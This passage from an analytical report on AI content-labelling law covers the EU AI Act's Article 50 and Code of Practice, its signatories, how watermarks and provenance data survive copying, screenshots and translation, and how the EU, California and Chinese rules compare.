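This is sensible advice for content that people will copy, but the Commission weakens it by also accepting a platform's own labelling tool. A company can comply on TikTok by switching on the platform's AI label, without putting a visible notice in the video, so a copy that someone saves and posts elsewhere may have no notice.

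### Who has signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and about half of them were small or recently founded. The European Commission's current list (2026) has 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers' section, and many organisations signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The deployers include Getty Images, Lufthansa and several Greek and Lithuanian news outlets.

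The list of providers doesn't appear to include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney or ByteDance. ElevenLabs and Suno, whose tools produced the voices in the New Hampshire call and the first "I Run", also seem to be missing. Companies missing from the list may still mark their output. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), Google names Apple and ElevenLabs as partners for SynthID.

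The companies that own YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn signed the Code as providers, but neither TikTok nor X appears on either list of signatories. The Code contains few commitments about what platforms do, even those owned by companies that signed.

### What happens when somebody makes a copy

For each kind of copying, the AI company's duties come first, because it marked the original. The question is whether anybody has a duty afterwards:

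| Kind of copying | What the AI company's marks should withstand | Duty on whoever copies or shares the content |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Compression, resizing, change of format | None under Article 50 |
| Screen capture | Screenshots and screen recordings | None |
| Recapture | Filming a screen, scanning a print, re-recording sound | None |
| Rewording with an AI tool | Paraphrase, translation and back | The tool's provider must mark a substantial rewrite, but not a translation |
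| Rewording by hand | Paraphrase | None |
| Re-performance | Not covered | None |
| Repost | The same alterations as an upload or capture | None, unless the poster also used AI professionally to make the content |

A platform that only distributes content that others upload is not a deployer, so it has no duty to keep a manifest or display a label. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks, and the Code encourages signatories that run platforms to do so.

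The same companies have a firmer commitment as AI developers. When someone asks a signatory's AI system to edit a marked picture, the company has to make its best efforts to keep the existing metadata. Google therefore has to try to preserve a manifest when a user edits a picture in Gemini, but is only encouraged to preserve one when a user uploads a video to YouTube.

The largest platforms do have a related duty under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure, including fakes made without AI, which Article 50 does not cover. But a platform can argue that it is reducing the risk in other ways, so this duty is much weaker than a rule to label every item whose mark the platform can read.

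**Screen capture and recapture.** Someone who screenshots AI-made content or films it on a television has no duty to say that it is AI-made, even if the copy has lost every signal. A single failed detection, like the European Broadcasting Union team's check of a photographed screen, probably wouldn't prove a breach, because the Code's standard is how well a company's marks work overall. Repeated failures after an ordinary alteration such as cropping, like those Reuters found in Meta's detector, would be harder to excuse.

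Article 50 also does not require the maker of a camera that signs its photographs to check for a watermark first, because a camera that signs a photograph of an AI picture on a screen has not generated or altered anything with AI.

A company whose chatbot paraphrases a text must mark the result if the chatbot changes the style, structure and meaning beyond minor corrections. But the Commission exempts AI translations. A translation tool can therefore remove an article's watermark by replacing every word, and the company behind it doesn't have to add a new mark. Anthropic marks Claude's translations anyway, but other companies could lawfully leave theirs unmarked.

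The exemption protects writers like the novelist whose translated chapter would otherwise be flagged as machine-written, but it also covers translations of AI-written articles. Requiring translation tools to check for an existing watermark would be one solution, though ordinary translation services can't access most companies' text detectors.

The rules would cover the first version of "I Run" if Haven made it now. The Commission counts AI music that resembles an artist's individual style as a deepfake in a creative work, so Suno would have to mark the audio and Haven would have to disclose the use of AI. Neither duty applies to a new recording by a human singer, even if AI wrote the song. The actors at the Wonka event also wouldn't have had to tell parents that AI wrote their script.

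A more serious case is a news presenter reading out an AI-written bulletin that nobody has checked. The rule on text would cover the script if it were published, and the rule on deepfakes would cover AI-made sound or video. Neither rule covers the broadcast itself, at least on a plain reading, although other broadcasting rules may apply.

Elon Musk would have had no duty to label the Harris parody when he shared it, because he hadn't used AI to make it. Chris Kohls, who made it, might have had that duty, but only if making videos counted as a professional activity, for instance because it earned him money regularly.

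The Commission's final guidelines exempt people who post a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity from labelling it. According to heise's *AI Transparency*, the draft would have required labels on privately made content that could influence political opinion once it appeared on social platforms. Under the final version, whoever made the fake picture of McConnell would probably not have to label a similar one now, though the provider of the generator would still have to mark it.

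Governments don't have this exemption, because public authorities can be deployers. The Commission also treats posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as distributing it in the EU. If the White House used an AI tool to add tears to a photograph today, its post would seem to need a label under European law, though European authorities would probably not try to enforce that.

An ordinary user who passes on an unmarked copy doesn't breach Article 50, even if they know AI made it. Other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation, still apply. The original deployer isn't responsible for copies reaching people outside the audience it could reasonably have foreseen. Signatories' terms of service must forbid users from deliberately removing metadata, but someone who takes a screenshot to send to a friend usually isn't trying to do that.

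### Human-reviewed text and artistic works

Publishers don't have to label AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must check the substance, including the facts, so a quick look or a spelling check is not enough. A website that posts AI-written articles automatically must therefore label them. The exemption also lapses if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review.

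This distinction is reasonable, since readers mostly need to know whether somebody has checked a story, but it will be hard to enforce. Under the Code, publishers must describe their review process and name who is responsible, but don't have to document the review of each article. A regulator who suspects that nobody read a particular article would have little to examine. The generator's watermark may still be in the text, but it can only help show that AI wrote the words. It can't show whether an editor reviewed them, because an editor may have checked every word and changed very few.

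If a work is obviously artistic, satirical or fictional to its audience, it still needs a disclosure, but the disclosure can go where it doesn't spoil the work. The Code suggests the credits, an exhibition leaflet, the packaging or a note beside a video. If content is both informative and creative, the ordinary labelling rules apply.

The European rules avoid the defect that the American judge found in California's election law. But a note beside a video is as easy to lose in copying as the word "parody" in Kohls's title. Satirists who expect people to share their work therefore have good reason to put a small permanent "AI" in the corner of the video, even though the rules allow a less durable label.

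### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act places duties on more of the companies that handle copies than the European rules do. It requires AI generators with more than a million monthly users to add hidden provenance data to images, video and sound, and to offer a free detection tool. Unlike the European rules, it does not cover text. A 2025 amendment set its starting date as 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50.

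The amendment also added the duties for platforms and device makers. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard and show users any information it contains about AI use. They must not knowingly strip the data where keeping it is feasible. These duties would address what happened to the Sora video in The Washington Post's test. They would help less with a screenshot, which has no manifest and may have only a company's own watermark, which the platform duties may not cover.

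From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users add provenance data to what they record. Many more people will then have cameras that can sign their recordings, including recordings of a screen.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have been in force since 1 September 2025. They require AI services to add visible labels to many kinds of content and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and display a notice. If a file has no hidden label, the notice can still describe the content as possibly AI-made if the user declared it, or as suspected if the platform found other traces. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

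| Who has a duty | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Must mark images, sound, video and text | Large ones must mark images, sound and video | Must add visible and hidden labels |
| Platforms | Encouraged to keep marks; the largest must reduce risks | Must keep and display provenance data from January 2027 | Must check metadata and display a notice |
| Makers of cameras and phones | None | Must offer provenance data on new devices from January 2028 | None specific to cameras |
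| Private people who post AI content | None | None | Must declare it |

Only the Chinese rules require ordinary users to declare AI-generated content they post, which could help when a screenshot has lost its metadata. But users may be dishonest or not know where the picture came from. If nobody declares it, the platform has to look for other traces and again risks mislabelling genuine footage. A legal duty on every user also gives the authorities another reason to pursue people for what they post. Europe avoids this by exempting private activity.

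### Feasibility, cost, privacy and open models

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the Commission, found no complete solution across all contexts and described trade-offs between robustness, privacy and cost. Supporters of the European approach don't claim otherwise. The two-layer rule is reasonable because signed metadata and watermarks fail in different ways.

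Critics can fairly object that the legal deadlines came before the standards. 凤凰网 reported on the day the December deadline passed that the EU was still drafting common technical rules for marking and detection. Google signed the Code but criticised the European rules in the same announcement, according to PPC Land (2026). There is also no pass mark, so a company cannot tell how often its watermark is allowed to fail after someone films a screen, and a regulator has no agreed failure rate to judge it against.

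Fritz reports that a C2PA manifest often exceeds 10 kilobytes, that signing certificates can be expensive, and that many image hosts remove large blocks of metadata to save space. Ten kilobytes adds only half a percent to a two-megabyte photograph but doubles the size of a ten-kilobyte thumbnail. Google appears to mark roughly half a billion new items a day, and adding ten kilobytes to each would take about five terabytes a day. Google could store that easily, but a small image host that serves mostly thumbnails would notice the increase.

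The Code lets small companies use another company's watermark and detector, and lets those with fewer than a million monthly users charge for unusually heavy use of a detector that is expensive to run. Writers have more commonly complained that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts rejected this claim, which fits the results of Google's trial with Gemini users.

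Article 50 requires a mark showing that AI was involved, but it doesn't require the mark to identify who used it. The Commission advises against processing information about the creator for this purpose, so the Code leaves fuller records of a file's history optional. The human-rights group WITNESS (2026) objected to this in the second draft, arguing that it sacrificed useful information about tools and edits to protect personal data. It wanted the information about tools and edits to be compulsory and the personal data kept separate.

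WITNESS has the better argument, because the name of an AI tool and a list of edits rarely identify anyone. The final Code adopts only part of the proposal. It encourages companies to store any personal information apart from the AI mark, but still lets them record only that AI made or altered the content. If AI had tidied the background of a photograph, a viewer could then learn that AI had altered it but not what had changed, which is the useful information.

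Fritz points out that a company that stores manifests on its server can see who looks up which content, much as a certificate authority can. SEAL, an alternative system, publishes signing keys through the internet's domain name system, so a checker can verify a signature without contacting a central service. The Code addresses part of this privacy problem by requiring companies that run online detectors to delete submitted files immediately after the check.

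Article 50 applies to AI systems released under open-source licences, but not to a model released on its own. The Commission only encourages developers to build watermarking into such models. A company that turns an open model into an app must mark the app's output, but somebody who runs the model on a home computer for personal use probably has no duty to do so, and can usually switch the watermark off.

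Extending the duty to model developers would make honest use easier to trace, because apps built on their models would include the watermark by default, but it would do little against determined forgers. Developers of open models can reasonably object that they would be responsible for a watermark that anyone could remove from the software. The Code already allows for a similar limitation in signed metadata, because a signing key stored on a user's own computer is hard to keep secret.

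California tries to control distribution instead. From January 2027, its law forbids websites that host AI systems for download from knowingly offering ones that don't add the required provenance data. This may reduce casual use of unmarked generators, but it can't remove copies people have already downloaded.
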